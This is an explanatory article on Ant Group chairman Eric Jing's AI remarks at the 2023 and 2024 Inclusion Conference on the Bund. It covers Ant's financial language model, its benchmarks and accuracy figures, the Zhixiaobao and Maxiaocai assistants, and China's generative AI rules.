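# Eric Jing's speeches on AI and trust at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund

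## Ant Group, Eric Jing and the Inclusion Conference

Eric Jing (Jing Xiandong, 井贤栋) is the chairman of Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay, and was its chief executive until February 2025. In September 2023 and September 2024, he gave speeches that dealt in part with artificial intelligence (AI) at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, a technology and finance event that Ant hosts in Shanghai. He described AI as infrastructure and called for AI accurate and dependable enough for work such as finance and medicine. Ant had a commercial reason to care about this, because in 2023 it was preparing to use a large language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) to answer customers' questions about funds and insurance. Customers will not use such a service unless they trust its answers, and they can lose savings if those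 answers are wrong.

Jing's background is in corporate finance. According to the Boao Forum for Asia's speaker profile, *Eric JING President* (2016), he was chief financial officer of Guangzhou Pepsi Cola Beverage from 2004 to 2006 and joined the e-commerce group Alibaba, Ant's affiliate, in 2007. He became Alipay's chief financial officer in September 2009, then chief operating officer of Ant Financial (Ant's name at the time) in October 2014 and its president in June 2015. The Singapore FinTech Festival's *Eric Jing* lists him as Ant's chief executive from October 2016 to December 2019, chairman from April 2018, and chief executive again from March 2021. He was both chairman and chief executive when he spoke in 2023 and 2024.

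### What Ant does and what an error costs

Alipay had more than one billion users in 2023, according to TelecomTV's *Ant Group's AI efforts build on its fintech heritage* (2023). The app is a digital wallet that also offers several financial products, and merchants use it to take payments. Pekingnology's *On Ant Group and 34 tech companies* (2021) explains that users can pay from a linked bank card or through Huabei, a virtual credit card, and can borrow small sums from Jiebei. Yu'e Bao, a money-market fund in the app, was once the largest of its kind in the world. Ant also runs platforms where fund managers and insurers offer their products, and an online bank, MYBank, which lends to small businesses and farmers. By late 2024, Ant was adding AI products for dining, ride-hailing, entertainment and health care, as Chen (2024) reported in *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown*.

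Mistakes do different kinds of harm in each of these businesses. In payments, a fraud check that is too lax lets a thief empty an account, and one that is too strict turns away an honest shopper. If an assistant on the wealth platform misstates a fund's risk, a customer may put savings into a product they would not have chosen and find out only when the market falls. An insurance error can stay hidden for years, until a claim fails. A bad credit decision can leave a small merchant without money for stock or with a debt the shop cannot repay. Leaks are also harmful, because payment records show where people go and what they buy, insurance files can hold medical histories, and a shop's sales figures are useful to its competitors.

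Language models can hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact. They generate likely text, which can be fluent even when it is false. Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, raised the problem at the 2023 conference. According to Shine's *Shanghai hosts flagship financial technology event* (2023), he said that generative AI systems have little notion of what it means to know something and cannot convey how sure they are. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun (2024) wrote that in specialist fields such as law and medicine, a wrong answer can lead a user to a decision that endangers health or property.

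As a technical remedy for leaks, Ant and others promote privacy-preserving computation, which lets parties compute on data without revealing it to one another. Xinmin Evening News (2023) described a simple form, in which the Shanghai cloud company UCloud supplies a sealed computing environment, or "sandbox", to Huhuibao, a city health insurance scheme with more than six million policyholders in 2023. The parties load their data into the sandbox, run the calculation there and take away only the result. This lets the scheme use the records of the city's medical insurance bureau without removing them from the sandbox. Other methods use cryptography to achieve a similar result. None of these methods makes an answer more accurate, so claims about privacy and accuracy need separate evidence.

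### Fraud and credit models before language models

Ant had used machine learning on its customers' transactions for years before it offered a language model. At the 2020 conference, Zhou Jun, one of its algorithm specialists, described a system called Risk-link, which assesses the risk of a transaction within 0.1 seconds. It uses graph learning, which is machine learning on networks of linked records, such as accounts and the payments between them. It also tracks each user's behaviour over time. In Wenhui Daily's *人人可用的花呗，怎么挡住“坏人”*, Zhou gives the example of a customer who has never bought luxury goods and suddenly starts buying a lot of them, which may mean a thief is using the account. The article gives no error rate, so it is unclear how many honest customers the system stopped.

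Credit worked similarly. Yu Quan, a senior director at Ant, told the same conference that the company learned more about a customer from each purchase and repayment through Huabei, and that the system raised credit limits accordingly. MYBank went further. In a case study, IFC (2020), the World Bank Group's arm for private-sector lending, described the bank's "3-1-0" model: three minutes to apply, one second to approve, and zero human involvement. The study also cited Peking University research that found digital credit scoring predicted default better than traditional bank models, partly because it used live transaction data.

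MYBank turned to satellite images for farmers, who leave fewer such traces. Duan (2020) described the process in *Ant's MYBank Uses Satellites to Assess Rural Assets*. The farmer marks out the land in Alipay or walks round it with a phone. Software then identifies the crops from the images, and another algorithm estimates the value of the harvest from prices and climate projections. A bank employee's visit could cost more than 1,000 yuan (about $147) per loan. MYBank's own developer put the accuracy of the satellite assessment at over 93%.

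All these systems produce a number or a decision, and later events, such as a borrower defaulting or a cardholder disputing a purchase, show whether it was right. Advice about a pension fund has no such built-in check. Ant's long record in fraud and credit scoring is therefore evidence that it can run automated decisions on a very large scale, but much weaker evidence that its language models will give sound answers.

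### The conference and its namesake

Ant Group planned the first conference for April 2020 but moved it to 24–26 September (Ant Group, 2020). Its English name was then the INCLUSION Fintech Conference. The Chinese name, 外滩大会, means "Bund conference", after Shanghai's historic waterfront. Ant and Alipay organised the event at the World Expo Park, with more than 40 forums, and the listed speakers included the head of the International Monetary Fund. Jing spoke as executive chairman, alongside Simon Hu, then chief executive. According to Ant Group's own summary (2020), Jing's theme was that digital technology makes financial services accessible to those who need them.

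Even then, Jing spoke about trust, though in connection with blockchain. A blockchain is a record shared by many computers and designed so that no single party can secretly change past entries. According to Wenhui Daily, Jing told a panel discussion that digitalisation needs a mechanism for trust and that blockchain had taken on that role. The panel talked over Rwandan coffee, whose origin buyers could trace by scanning a code on the package. Blockchain deals with a narrower problem than the one language models pose. It can show that nobody has altered a record since it was entered, but not that the record was true in the first place.

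The event has had official backing from the start. Shine's *Shanghai forum to focus on tech for sustainable future* (2023) says the 2020 edition was held under the guidance of the Shanghai government, with support from the city's financial regulatory bureau and the Huangpu district government. In 2023 the organising committee included Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and other universities, Shanghai United Media Group, a local investment company and Ant, and a deputy mayor gave the opening speech. Shine calls the 2023 conference the third, but the South China Morning Post's *CEO of fintech giant Ant Group pledges support for digital yuan* calls it the second and explains that China's zero-Covid policy had prevented the event in the previous two years. The Post's count fits the known dates better, though Alibaba owns the newspaper, which may affect its coverage of Ant. The conference has since moved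 well beyond financial technology. The 2026 edition, on 9–12 September, focused on AI, and the organisers expected over 600 speakers and other participants and more than 300 exhibiting companies, according to China Daily's *Shanghai's Bund to host AI inclusion conference* (2026).

The Bund Summit, a separate event with a similar name, did more to shape Ant's fortunes. It is a gathering of bankers and regulators, and it met in Shanghai a month after the first Inclusion Conference. Coinspeaker's *Alibaba Founder Jack Ma Highlights Digital Currencies Are Future* (2020) names the China Finance 40 Forum, a think tank, as its organiser. The governor of the central bank gave a keynote there, *Building new development patterns and expanding the opening up* (2020). On 24 October Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and then Ant's controlling shareholder, criticised bank regulation at the summit. Ant had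 priced its shares for a stock market listing the night before. In the unofficial translation on the blog Interconnected, Ma likened the Basel Accords, the international standards on bank risk, to a "seniors club" and accused banks of a "pawnshop mentality" because they lend against collateral. He compared regulators to people trying to run an airport with the methods of a railway station. He wanted lending to be based on credit records built from big data, which was Ant's line of business.

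### The halted listing and the restructuring

Ten days later, on 3 November, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was to begin. The listing would have raised about $35 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, the largest share sale in history, as Fortune (2020) reported. The exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) states that regulators had summoned the company's ultimate controller, its executive chairman and its chief executive to an interview. Jing was the executive chairman. The exchange also cited changes in financial technology regulation, and Ant then halted the Hong Kong listing too. Press accounts, including TelecomTV's, usually connect the halt with Ma's speech. The timing makes that plausible, but the exchange's decision does not mention the speech.

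Jing returned as chief executive in March 2021, in time to carry out the restructuring that regulators wanted. Pan Gongsheng, a deputy governor of the central bank, set out its five parts on 12 April in a statement translated in Caixin Global's *PBOC Q&A* (2021). Ant had to end unfair practices in payments, including the improper links between Alipay and its lending products. It had to break up its "information monopoly" and collect personal data only in a way that was "legal, minimal and necessary". It had to apply to become a financial holding company, so that regulators could supervise all its financial businesses together. It also had to correct violations in credit, insurance and wealth management, and shrink Yu'e Bao. Pan added that internet platforms should not use technology as a "protective coat" for breaking the law. The data requirement affects Ant's later AI work most directly,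 because Ant now has to justify collecting the customer data it wants to use in its models.

The process took more than two years. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and Alibaba (2023) told the Hong Kong stock exchange that no shareholder would control Ant any longer. A company spokesperson said Ant had no plans for a new listing (TechNode, 2023). On 7 July 2023 financial regulators fined the group 7.1 billion yuan ($984 million) for violations in areas including consumer protection, payments, money-laundering controls and the sale of investment funds (Caixin Global, 2023). These areas overlapped with much of what Ant's AI assistant would soon cover. The securities regulator said that most of the outstanding problems at platform companies were now fixed and that its work would shift to "normalised supervision" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). Ant still lacked its holding company licence. Jing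 gave his speech on AI two months later.

### China's rules for public generative AI services

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, 2023) together with six other government bodies. The measures are dated 10 July 2023, three days after the fine, and took effect on 15 August. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public (Article 2).

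Article 17 requires a security assessment only for public services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", phrases the measures do not define. It also requires providers of these services to file their algorithms with the authorities under earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. Article 23 requires providers to obtain any licence that other laws demand for their service, which matters in finance.

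Article 4 of the measures requires providers to take effective steps, suited to the type of service, to make the service more transparent and the generated content more accurate and reliable. Article 7 calls for similar efforts to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data, and Article 8 requires spot checks where people label that data by hand. The measures require effort on accuracy but set no maximum error rate and prescribe no test. Apart from the phrase about the type of service, they do not distinguish a chatbot that recommends restaurants from one that explains an insurance policy. Article 9 is stronger because it makes the provider legally responsible as the producer of the content. Under Article 11, providers may not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep inputs that identify a user. The authorities can order corrections and,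 if a provider refuses, suspend the service.

The State Administration for Market Regulation later added detail in a national standard, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers training data, models and safety measures, and has an appendix on assessment methods. In a note to *Cybersecurity Technology*, the English version from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, the translator doubts how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

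The distinction between public and non-public use mattered to Ant in September 2023. The company could test a financial assistant with a closed group, but its new consumer assistant, Zhixiaobao 2.0, was still waiting for regulatory approval when Jing spoke.

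## The 2023 speech and Ant's financial language model

### What Jing said on 7 September

Jing spoke at the main forum on Thursday 7 September 2023, the opening day of the conference. Two short press accounts outline the speech. *Ant Group pivots on self-developed LLMs* (Peng, 2023) summarised it for the Chinese news site Jiemian. The South China Morning Post quoted parts of it in English, working from Chinese media reports.

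According to Peng, Jing said that large language models would send ripples through AI, just as the iPhone had transformed the smartphone industry. The South China Morning Post has a longer version, in which the models reshape commerce "like throwing a stone into a pool" and the first wave replaces work in customer operations, marketing and sales. The wording is probably Jing's, since Peng attributes the same image of ripples and almost the same list of jobs to him. Much of this work is writing and conversation, which language models can imitate, and Ant had plenty of it on its fund and insurance platforms.

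The list does not include programming, although Ant released CodeFuse, a model that writes computer code, the next day. Liu Shufeng, chairman of the financial software company Hundsun, thought AI might eventually write 80% of code and leave the core 20% to people (杨 and 金, 2023). In the same newspaper report, the Yale economist Robert Shiller was more cautious about the pace of change, saying it would take several years to understand AI's full effect and that the stock market should not overreact.

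Jing also expected AI to improve privacy-preserving computation, blockchain and digital currencies, all areas in which Ant already worked. As examples, Peng says that growing concern about privacy would make privacy-preserving computation more prominent and that advances in blockchain would help digital currencies spread, but does not explain what AI contributes in either case. One plausible link between AI and privacy-preserving computation is that companies training models want data that other organisations will not hand over.

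The South China Morning Post led with the digital yuan, or e-CNY, the electronic currency issued by China's central bank. Jing said it could be as valuable to the industrial internet, meaning the digital links between businesses, as mobile payments had been to the consumer internet, because software can release an e-CNY payment when a condition is met. For example, if a shop orders a thousand jackets from a factory, one blockchain could record the order and delivery while another handles the money. If the two systems can exchange data, the delivery record triggers the payment, and the factory does not have to ask for it.

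As with the Rwandan coffee, the blockchain cannot detect a false entry, so a false record of a delivery would still release the money. The arrangement also does not need a language model, because the condition is a simple rule. AI might help by reading shipping documents or spotting a forged receipt, but that goes beyond the reported argument.

### An argument about infrastructure

Together, these remarks amount to a plan for technology that many other businesses would use. Language models would handle requests and documents, privacy-preserving computation would give access to data, blockchains would keep shared records, and the digital yuan would settle payments. Ant would build the models itself, an approach Peng calls "full-stack self-development." The company makes its own foundation models, which are large general models, and derives industry-specific models from them. This gives Ant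 control over training and updates, but it also means that a flaw in the foundation model can pass into every product built on it.

Jiang Guofei, who ran Ant's digital technology business, made a more detailed case the same day about trade between companies. He said distrust prevents some deals and makes others expensive, because each side keeps checking the other. 徐 and colleagues (2023) reported in Wenhui Daily, in *AI不但改变生活，也为科学研究带来更多可能*, that Jiang proposed a remedy in stages. Connected devices would first record physical goods, so that the data was sound from the start. Blockchain would then establish rights to the data and preserve evidence, while privacy-preserving computation would protect the data in use. AI would come last, to extract value from the data. None of these stages would help a customer decide whether to believe an assistant's answer.

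Jing does not call AI "infrastructure" in either press account of his 2023 speech. Ant Group (2023) did use the word about itself in the company description at the end of a press release on 8 September, where it said it aimed to "build the infrastructure and platforms" for the digital transformation of services.

Jing had made a similar argument about other technologies in 2020, when he named cloud computing, distributed databases and blockchain as the core of a new financial system, according to 阿思达克's *蚂蚁集团井贤栋:支付宝已与逾2,000间金融机构深度合作*. The news site Huanqiu's report on the 2023 conference still listed databases, privacy-preserving computation and blockchain as "root technologies" and put AI among the applications. Later commentary compared AI itself with basic utilities. For example, the columnist 节点财经 (2026) likened it to electricity, the internet and cloud computing in *2026外滩大会，我们该读懂哪些信号？*.

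### Safety on the opening day

The only safety topics in the two accounts of Jing's speech are privacy and security compliance, and Jing raised them as reasons to expect more demand for privacy-preserving computation. He Jifeng, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a much stronger warning that day. He compared life with large language models to being in a dark forest, where people sense danger everywhere but cannot see it. He said that private information could leak during training or use, and that people might have to choose between their privacy and the service.

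He Jifeng's answer was alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match human values and its designers' intentions. According to 徐, he described two methods. In one, people judge a model's outputs, and training rewards the model for the better ones. In the other, developers write explicit principles, and the system uses them to rank outputs automatically. He Jifeng compared alignment to the headband that restrains the Monkey King in the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*. He added that the people doing the training must also follow human values.

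Michael Jordan's criticism that language models cannot convey how certain their answers are applies even more directly to financial advice. A good adviser sometimes has to say that the evidence is too weak to support a recommendation. If a model presents a fund's published fee and a forecast of next month's share prices with equal confidence, the customer cannot tell from its answers which is uncertain.

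Neither account mentions hallucination or the accuracy of answers, though Jing may have said more about safety than these short news reports include. Ant's executives discussed hallucination and accuracy the following day, when they presented the company's new model.

### How Ant built the financial model

Ant announced its financial LLM on 8 September 2023, having started the project at the end of 2022. According to Ant Group, it built the model on its own general-purpose language model. The training data included more than one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text and hundreds of billions of tokens from material containing Chinese financial documents. Ant then used more than 600,000 instructions from over 300 real industry use cases to prepare the model for financial tasks.

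A model learns the patterns of language from general text, and the vocabulary and facts of finance from financial documents. Instructions are sample requests, usually paired with suitable responses, that train the model to do a particular job. For example, a question about whether a policy covers a hospital stay might be paired with the answer an insurance specialist would give. Ant's totals average roughly 2,000 instructions per use case, though the number for each may have varied widely. A model trained this way can still hallucinate or learn an outdated fee from an old document.

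According to the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, Ant vice president Xu Peng said the general model used a "prefix" structure, unlike ChatGPT. Before it starts to answer, a prefix model can relate each word of a question to the words on both sides of it, while ChatGPT's type of model relates each word only to earlier ones. He also described models that combine text and images, and said Ant would build industry models for security, finance and services on this base.

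Ant Group said that its cluster could contain up to 10,000 graphics processors of different kinds, and that training on a group of 1,000 used 40% of their theoretical computing capacity. It also said that it ran reinforcement learning from human feedback, the first of the two alignment methods He Jifeng had described, at 3.59 times the speed of an unnamed industry benchmark. These figures concern the cost and speed of training. Ant did not report how often human feedback had corrected false or unsuitable financial answers.

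Ant had many competitors. Wenhui Daily cited a count of 116 Chinese models with more than one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about 18 of them for finance. Du Xiaoman, a financial technology company linked to the search company Baidu, had released its Xuanyuan model in May, and more than 100 financial institutions had applied to use it. Hundsun showed an assistant for finance workers that ran on its own model, LightGPT.

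### Wang Xiaohang's four conditions

In Ant's press release, Wang Xiaohang, the Ant vice president in charge of the financial LLM, said that such a model needs language capabilities, domain knowledge, domain expertise and security capabilities to be useful. Wang called these both prerequisites and key challenges. A model with domain knowledge but not domain expertise might correctly identify the riskier of two funds, yet fail to steer a customer who needs the money next year away from it.

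Wang Jun, who headed Ant's wealth business, described the consumer assistant Zhixiaobao 2.0 in nearly the same four parts. 鉅亨網 reported that she called security the foundation and said "controllable and trustworthy" guardrails would keep the content safe and compliant with financial rules. Guardrails are checks around a model that can block a request or change an answer. They can fail by letting a misleading recommendation through or refusing a harmless question about fees. 鉅亨網 gave no rate for either failure.

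Speakers from outside Ant raised difficulties that the four conditions leave out. Xu Dongliang, Du Xiaoman's chief technology officer, told the conference that people did not yet fully understand the risks of large models. He also said the models were hard to update, while financial information goes out of date quickly. Zhao Xinge, a finance professor at the China Europe International Business School, made a similar point about updating in an interview with Wenhui Daily. He added that models are hard to explain, so a firm has difficulty showing regulators how it reached a decision. Wang Xiaohang said Ant combined the model with domain knowledge and industry services. Such a system could look up current prices instead of relying on what the model had learned, but Ant did not explain in its press release how its system worked.

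Xu Dongliang proposed that technology companies supply a general or financial model, and that each financial institution train it further on its own data and run it privately. This would keep customer records inside the institution, but each institution would have to test its own version.

Ant Group (2026) described the requirements in terms that are easier to check when it released another finance model at the 2026 conference, saying that financial work depends on "trustworthy sources, consistent definitions, accurate calculations and auditable outputs". Outsiders can also test this model. Its model card, Ant Group's *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin*, describes a system with 124 billion parameters that prioritises authoritative sources in its searches.

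### The two assistants and their closed tests

Ant announced two products that used the 2023 model. Zhixiaobao 2.0, for consumers, offered market analysis, reviews of a customer's investments, suggestions on how to divide savings between assets, and investor education. It had been in closed tests for about six months, so testing must have begun around March, a few months after the model project started. It still needed regulatory approval before its public release.

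Zhixiaozhu 1.0 was for finance professionals, who could check its work before it reached a customer. It came in six versions, including ones for customer service, investment research and insurance claims. Wenhui Daily reported that the research version could help each analyst extract the reasoning and opinions from more than 100 reports and news items a day, and work out the causes of over 40 financial events. The newspaper described the results as high quality but did not give an error rate. An analyst who spent an entire eight-hour day checking 100 summaries would have less than five minutes for each, and would have to trust many of them without reading the originals.

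Wang Xiaohang told the conference that Ant's "entire financial business has quickly switched to the LLM paradigm", according to *Chinese fintech giant Ant Group unveils own AI large language model* (Cao, 2023). But the press release issued the same day says that the financial LLM was still in closed tests on Ant's wealth and insurance platforms and that Ant had integrated it into various services. Wang was therefore probably describing how Ant now developed its services, rather than claiming that all its customers were already using the model.

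### Fin-Eval and the professional exams

Ant's main evidence for the model's quality came from Fin-Eval, a test the company had written. Fin-Eval covers 28 types of financial task in five areas: cognition, generation, domain knowledge, professional thinking and compliance. The tasks include extracting the main views from research reports, identifying what a customer wants and reasoning about financial events. FinEval, without a hyphen, is a separate benchmark by academic researchers.

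Ant Group said that its model beat general-purpose models in all five areas and beat the "industry average" in tests that included those three tasks. The press release does not give scores, name the competing models or define the industry average. It also omits results for the other 25 task types, so the model could have done poorly on some of them. Wenhui Daily went further and reported that the model had reached the level of industry experts in the same three tasks. A model can beat the average competitor and still do worse than a human expert.

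Ant had good reasons to write its own test, since it knew what its customers asked and where a general model was likely to fail. But the test could also favour Ant's model. If the questions resembled the 300 use cases behind the training instructions, Ant's model had been trained on similar tasks and its competitors had not. Ant also decided which tasks to include and what counted as a good answer. This doesn't show that the result was false, but it makes a win on Fin-Eval weaker evidence than a win on a test that outsiders wrote and kept secret until the models had answered it.

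Ant made Fin-Eval public, so other researchers can inspect the questions and run the test on other models. But developers can also train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and later scores may then reflect memorization more than skill.

Wenhui Daily reported that in August the model had also passed tests based on professional qualification exams in securities, insurance, medicine and pharmacy. These exams are a useful addition to Fin-Eval because people outside Ant set the standards. But exam questions usually contain all the facts needed to answer them, while a customer may leave out a debt, an illness or a plan to buy a house. Practice questions are also widely available, and the newspaper does not say whether Ant removed them from the training data.

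### What 95% accuracy means

The most specific figure in Ant's press release was Zhixiaobao 2.0's 95% accuracy in "financial intention recognition", the step in which the system works out what a customer wants. Someone who asks "Can I take my money out?" may want to know the withdrawal rules, the fee or whether it is a good time to sell. If the system picks the wrong meaning, it can give accurate information that doesn't answer the customer's question.

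At 95% accuracy in understanding queries, the assistant would misinterpret 50,000 of every million. Ant did not publish how often the assistant correctly answered the queries it understood. As an illustration, if that rate were 90%, 855,000 of the million queries would get a correct answer and 145,000 would not.

An average can also hide poor results on difficult questions. If 900,000 of the million queries were routine and the system understood 99% of them, it could understand only 59% of the other 100,000 and still average 95%. The assistant might then understand almost every request to check a balance but misread about two in five questions about whether to sell a pension fund. Ant did not break its figure down by type of question.

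Ant said that Zhixiaobao 2.0 could hold high-quality conversations over many turns, but longer conversations give the system more chances to go wrong. If a customer asks five questions and the system has an independent 95% chance of understanding each one, the chance that it understands all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The real chance could be higher if earlier questions help the system interpret later ones, or lower if one early mistake leads to others.

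## The 2024 conference: professional-grade AI, new assistants and data security

### Jing's remarks in 2024

Ant brought three consumer AI assistants to the conference of 5–7 September 2024, but the main reports do not quote Jing. TechNode (2024) listed the keynote speakers at the opening forum as Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, Michael Jordan, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Cyril Han (Han Xinyi), then Ant's president, introduced the company's new app, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tech company Ant Group launches AI life assistant* (2024). Jing may have spoken at another session, since the event had over 500 speakers in 37 forums, but no text of a September speech has been found.

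At the opening forum, Wang Jian called cloud computing the infrastructure of the AI era. He said industries would need to combine data, models and computing power, which takes more than adding AI to an existing business.

Jing had focused on data six months earlier, in a panel on 25 March at the China Development Forum, an annual meeting in Beijing hosted by a research centre of China's cabinet. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary of the panel (2024), he said that industry's growing use of large language models was increasing demand for high-quality data. Much of this data sits in "silos", the separate systems of organisations that do not share it. Jing thought technology could make the exchange of data trustworthy, and that smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, could divide the proceeds. For example, if a hospital and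 an insurer both supplied records to a model that detects false claims, a smart contract could pay each of them whenever someone used the model.

He added that AI demanded more of privacy-preserving computation, because different uses of data need algorithms of different complexity. He hoped the value of data would one day flow like tap water, safe and available at any time. This is the closest he came in the summary to describing AI or its inputs as a utility.

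Jing was talking about trust between organisations, as Jiang Guofei had the year before, rather than a customer's trust in an assistant's answers. Cristiano Amon, the chief executive of the chipmaker Qualcomm, did mention accuracy on the panel. He expected AI that runs on people's own devices to be faster, more accurate and more reliable.

### Professional-grade AI and how to measure it

Jing's colleagues made Ant's case for professional-grade AI that year. Gu Jinjie, who ran Ant's department for language model applications, spoke on 5 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, another annual event in Shanghai. According to AntTech's *Ant Group's Alipay Smart Assistant and Other AI Applications Featured*, Ant believed that "professional agents" could solve the problems that general models have in demanding industries. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as searching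 a database or placing an order, as well as producing text. Gu said a true assistant "must understand users, get things done, and be reliable".

Researchers were already using the term. *Professional Agents*, a February 2024 paper, proposed agents that acquire "professional-level competencies". A developer gives each agent a role, its main tasks and the relevant data, and the agent improves through human feedback and interaction with other agents.

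In December, Ant was more specific about the weaknesses of general models in an account of its AI work that China Daily (2024) carried. It listed weak knowledge of specialist fields, poor complex reasoning and the difficulty of putting a model to work from start to finish. These failures need separate tests. An exam on insurance rules would catch an assistant that doesn't know a policy has a waiting period. It would miss one that knows the rule but fails to apply it to a customer who changed policies halfway through the year, or one that works out the right answer but submits the claim to the wrong insurer.

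Accuracy is the easiest requirement to state, and specialists could test it by marking a random sample of real answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Deciding how many errors to accept is harder. TechNode's *From vision to reality* (2024) reports that Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, told the September conference that a model with a single-digit error rate could count as reliable and turn from an assistant into a productivity tool. That error rate may be acceptable for drafting advertisements. But Ant's new financial assistant had 70 million monthly users, and if each asked one question a month, a 9% error rate would produce 6.3 million wrong answers a month. A useful test would also treat misreading a pension question as a worse error than summarizing the news clumsily.

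Reliability is different from average accuracy, because two assistants with the same average can fail in different ways. If both are right 90% of the time, one might always get the same tenth of questions wrong, while the other has a 10% chance of error on every question. Asking the second assistant three times and taking the majority answer would cut its error rate to about 3% if its mistakes are independent. Repetition would not help with the first, but its operator could find the topics it fails on and send those questions to a person. Testers have to ask the same question repeatedly and in different words to tell the two apart.

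Ant's requirements include little about uncertainty. At the opening forum, Jordan repeated his 2023 criticism on this point and contrasted AI systems with people, who handle uncertainty well by working together. Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory made much the same point at another session. According to Wenhui Daily (2024), he said that larger models would still hallucinate and would not know when they did not know something.

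An assistant's ability to signal doubt can matter as much as higher average accuracy. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. If it marks 150 answers as doubtful, including 80 of the wrong ones, only 20 of the other 850 are wrong, or about 2.4%. A customer could act on those 850 and take the doubtful ones to an adviser. If the assistant chose the 150 at random, the error rate among the rest would still be about 10%. Testers can measure this ability by grouping answers by the assistant's stated confidence. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

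Jordan also argued that AI designers need to think about incentives, as economists do. Accuracy tests tend to miss problems with incentives. An assistant could describe a fund accurately and still serve its customer badly if it mentions the fund mainly because the seller wants it to.

At the conference, Ant and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, released a report on trustworthy uses of large models in finance, health care and government. According to AntTech's *2024 Inclusion·Bund Conference Forum*, the report's framework covers professionalism, controllability, authenticity and safety. The list resembles the four conditions Wang Xiaohang set for a financial model in 2023, but adds authenticity. AntTech's summary gives no test or minimum score for any part of the framework. The same forum set up an industry alliance of 12 founding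 members, with committees for medicine, finance and basic technology, which could in principle agree on such tests.

### Zhixiaobao, the everyday assistant

Zhixiaobao was the name of Ant's financial assistant in 2023, but in September 2024 Ant gave the name to an app for everyday errands. Ant Group (2024) said that users could type or speak to the app to order meals, hail taxis, book tickets and find places to eat or go out. They could download it separately or open it by pulling down Alipay's home page. It runs on Ant's BaiLing model, but other companies provide the taxi or meal through Alipay. Han summed up the aim for such products as "easy to use, useful, and affordable".

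The app also contained specialised agents, including an English tutor and a fitness coach. On a separate platform, merchants could build agents in as little as a minute, without writing code, and add them to Zhixiaobao. A merchant's agent may well have better information about the shop's stock and opening hours than a general model does. However, Ant's announcement does not describe any review of these agents, so it is unclear who checks them.

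Steven Lee tried the app for TechNode. It found him a HelloBike shared bicycle and let him unlock it by scanning a code from the chat window. Its answers about the weather and the video game *Black Myth: Wukong* were fairly satisfactory, and it could recommend hotpot restaurants and plan an evening walk through the city. But it sometimes gave irrelevant answers. All of its quick services belonged to Alibaba's network of companies, so it could not track a delivery from rival retailer JD.com. Lee concluded that it provided certain services but was not yet an all-in-one assistant.

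He did not report how many questions he asked, so an error rate cannot be calculated from his review. Still, the review is evidence from outside Ant, and it covers an aspect of trust that accuracy scores don't measure. A user who asks for the best way to send a parcel may get a correct answer about Alibaba's partners and never learn of a cheaper rival. Lee also found that the app asked users to turn on service shortcuts, which allowed it to share their personal and order details with other companies as needed. Some sharing is unavoidable, since a taxi driver needs to know where to go.

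Mistakes in this kind of work are often easy to spot, because users can see a wrong destination or a wrong dish on the screen. Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, was still cautious. He told Huanqiu at the conference that models performed very well in settings such as chat but often could not finish complex real-world tasks on their own, partly because they hallucinate.

### Maxiaocai, the financial manager

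Maxiaocai took over the job that Zhixiaobao 2.0 had been meant to do in 2023. It offers market commentary, explanations of financial terms and personalised investment advice through Alipay and Ant's wealth app, Ant Fortune. Ant Group (2024) said that public testing had begun in early 2024 and that the service had 70 million monthly active users by August, 45% of them in smaller cities, below the third tier of China's informal ranking. Wang Jun, the president of Ant Fortune, said financial services had often been costly and hard to reach because they required so much expertise. People without a human adviser have the most to gain from such a service, but they are also less likely to have someone who can tell them when it is wrong.

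The advice draws on many sources. More than 200 institutions were connected to the platform, including fund managers, securities firms and financial media, along with over 15,000 people who write or make videos about finance. Wang Xiaohang said that Maxiaocai combined the model's general knowledge and language skills with the products, market information and services on Ant Fortune. One answer could therefore rest on a fund's official documents and another on a commentator's opinion. Customers need to see what kind of source an answer relies on, especially when that source also sells the product.

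A Wenhui Daily reporter tried the upgraded version at the conference. When asked about a listed company's results, it immediately produced an illustrated summary of changes in revenue and other main figures. The reporter did not say whether the figures matched the company's accounts, which would have been simple to check. Summaries of this kind are a good first test for a financial assistant because the correct numbers are public, while personal advice is harder to judge. Li Yongsen, a finance professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper that such experiments were still rare in a field as exacting as wealth management, though he thought financial agents would arrive sooner or later.

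Ant had developed a method for checking answers before sending them to customers. According to BestHub, a technology site, the method divides the work among four agents, called Plan, Execute, Express and Review. Suppose a customer asks why a fund has fallen. The planner breaks this into smaller questions, such as which shares the fund owns and how their prices have moved. The executor looks up the holdings and does the calculations, the expresser writes the reply, and the reviewer checks it.

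A reviewer of this kind can catch a sum that does not add up or a reply that ignores half the question. It is less likely to catch an error in a document that all four agents rely on. If the reviewer uses the same language model as the writer, both may also get the same fact wrong. When Ant announced Maxiaocai, it did not mention this procedure or say when a human adviser would look at an answer. In July 2024, Ant reported 95% accuracy in recognising what customers wanted from its financial assistant, the same figure it had given the previous September.

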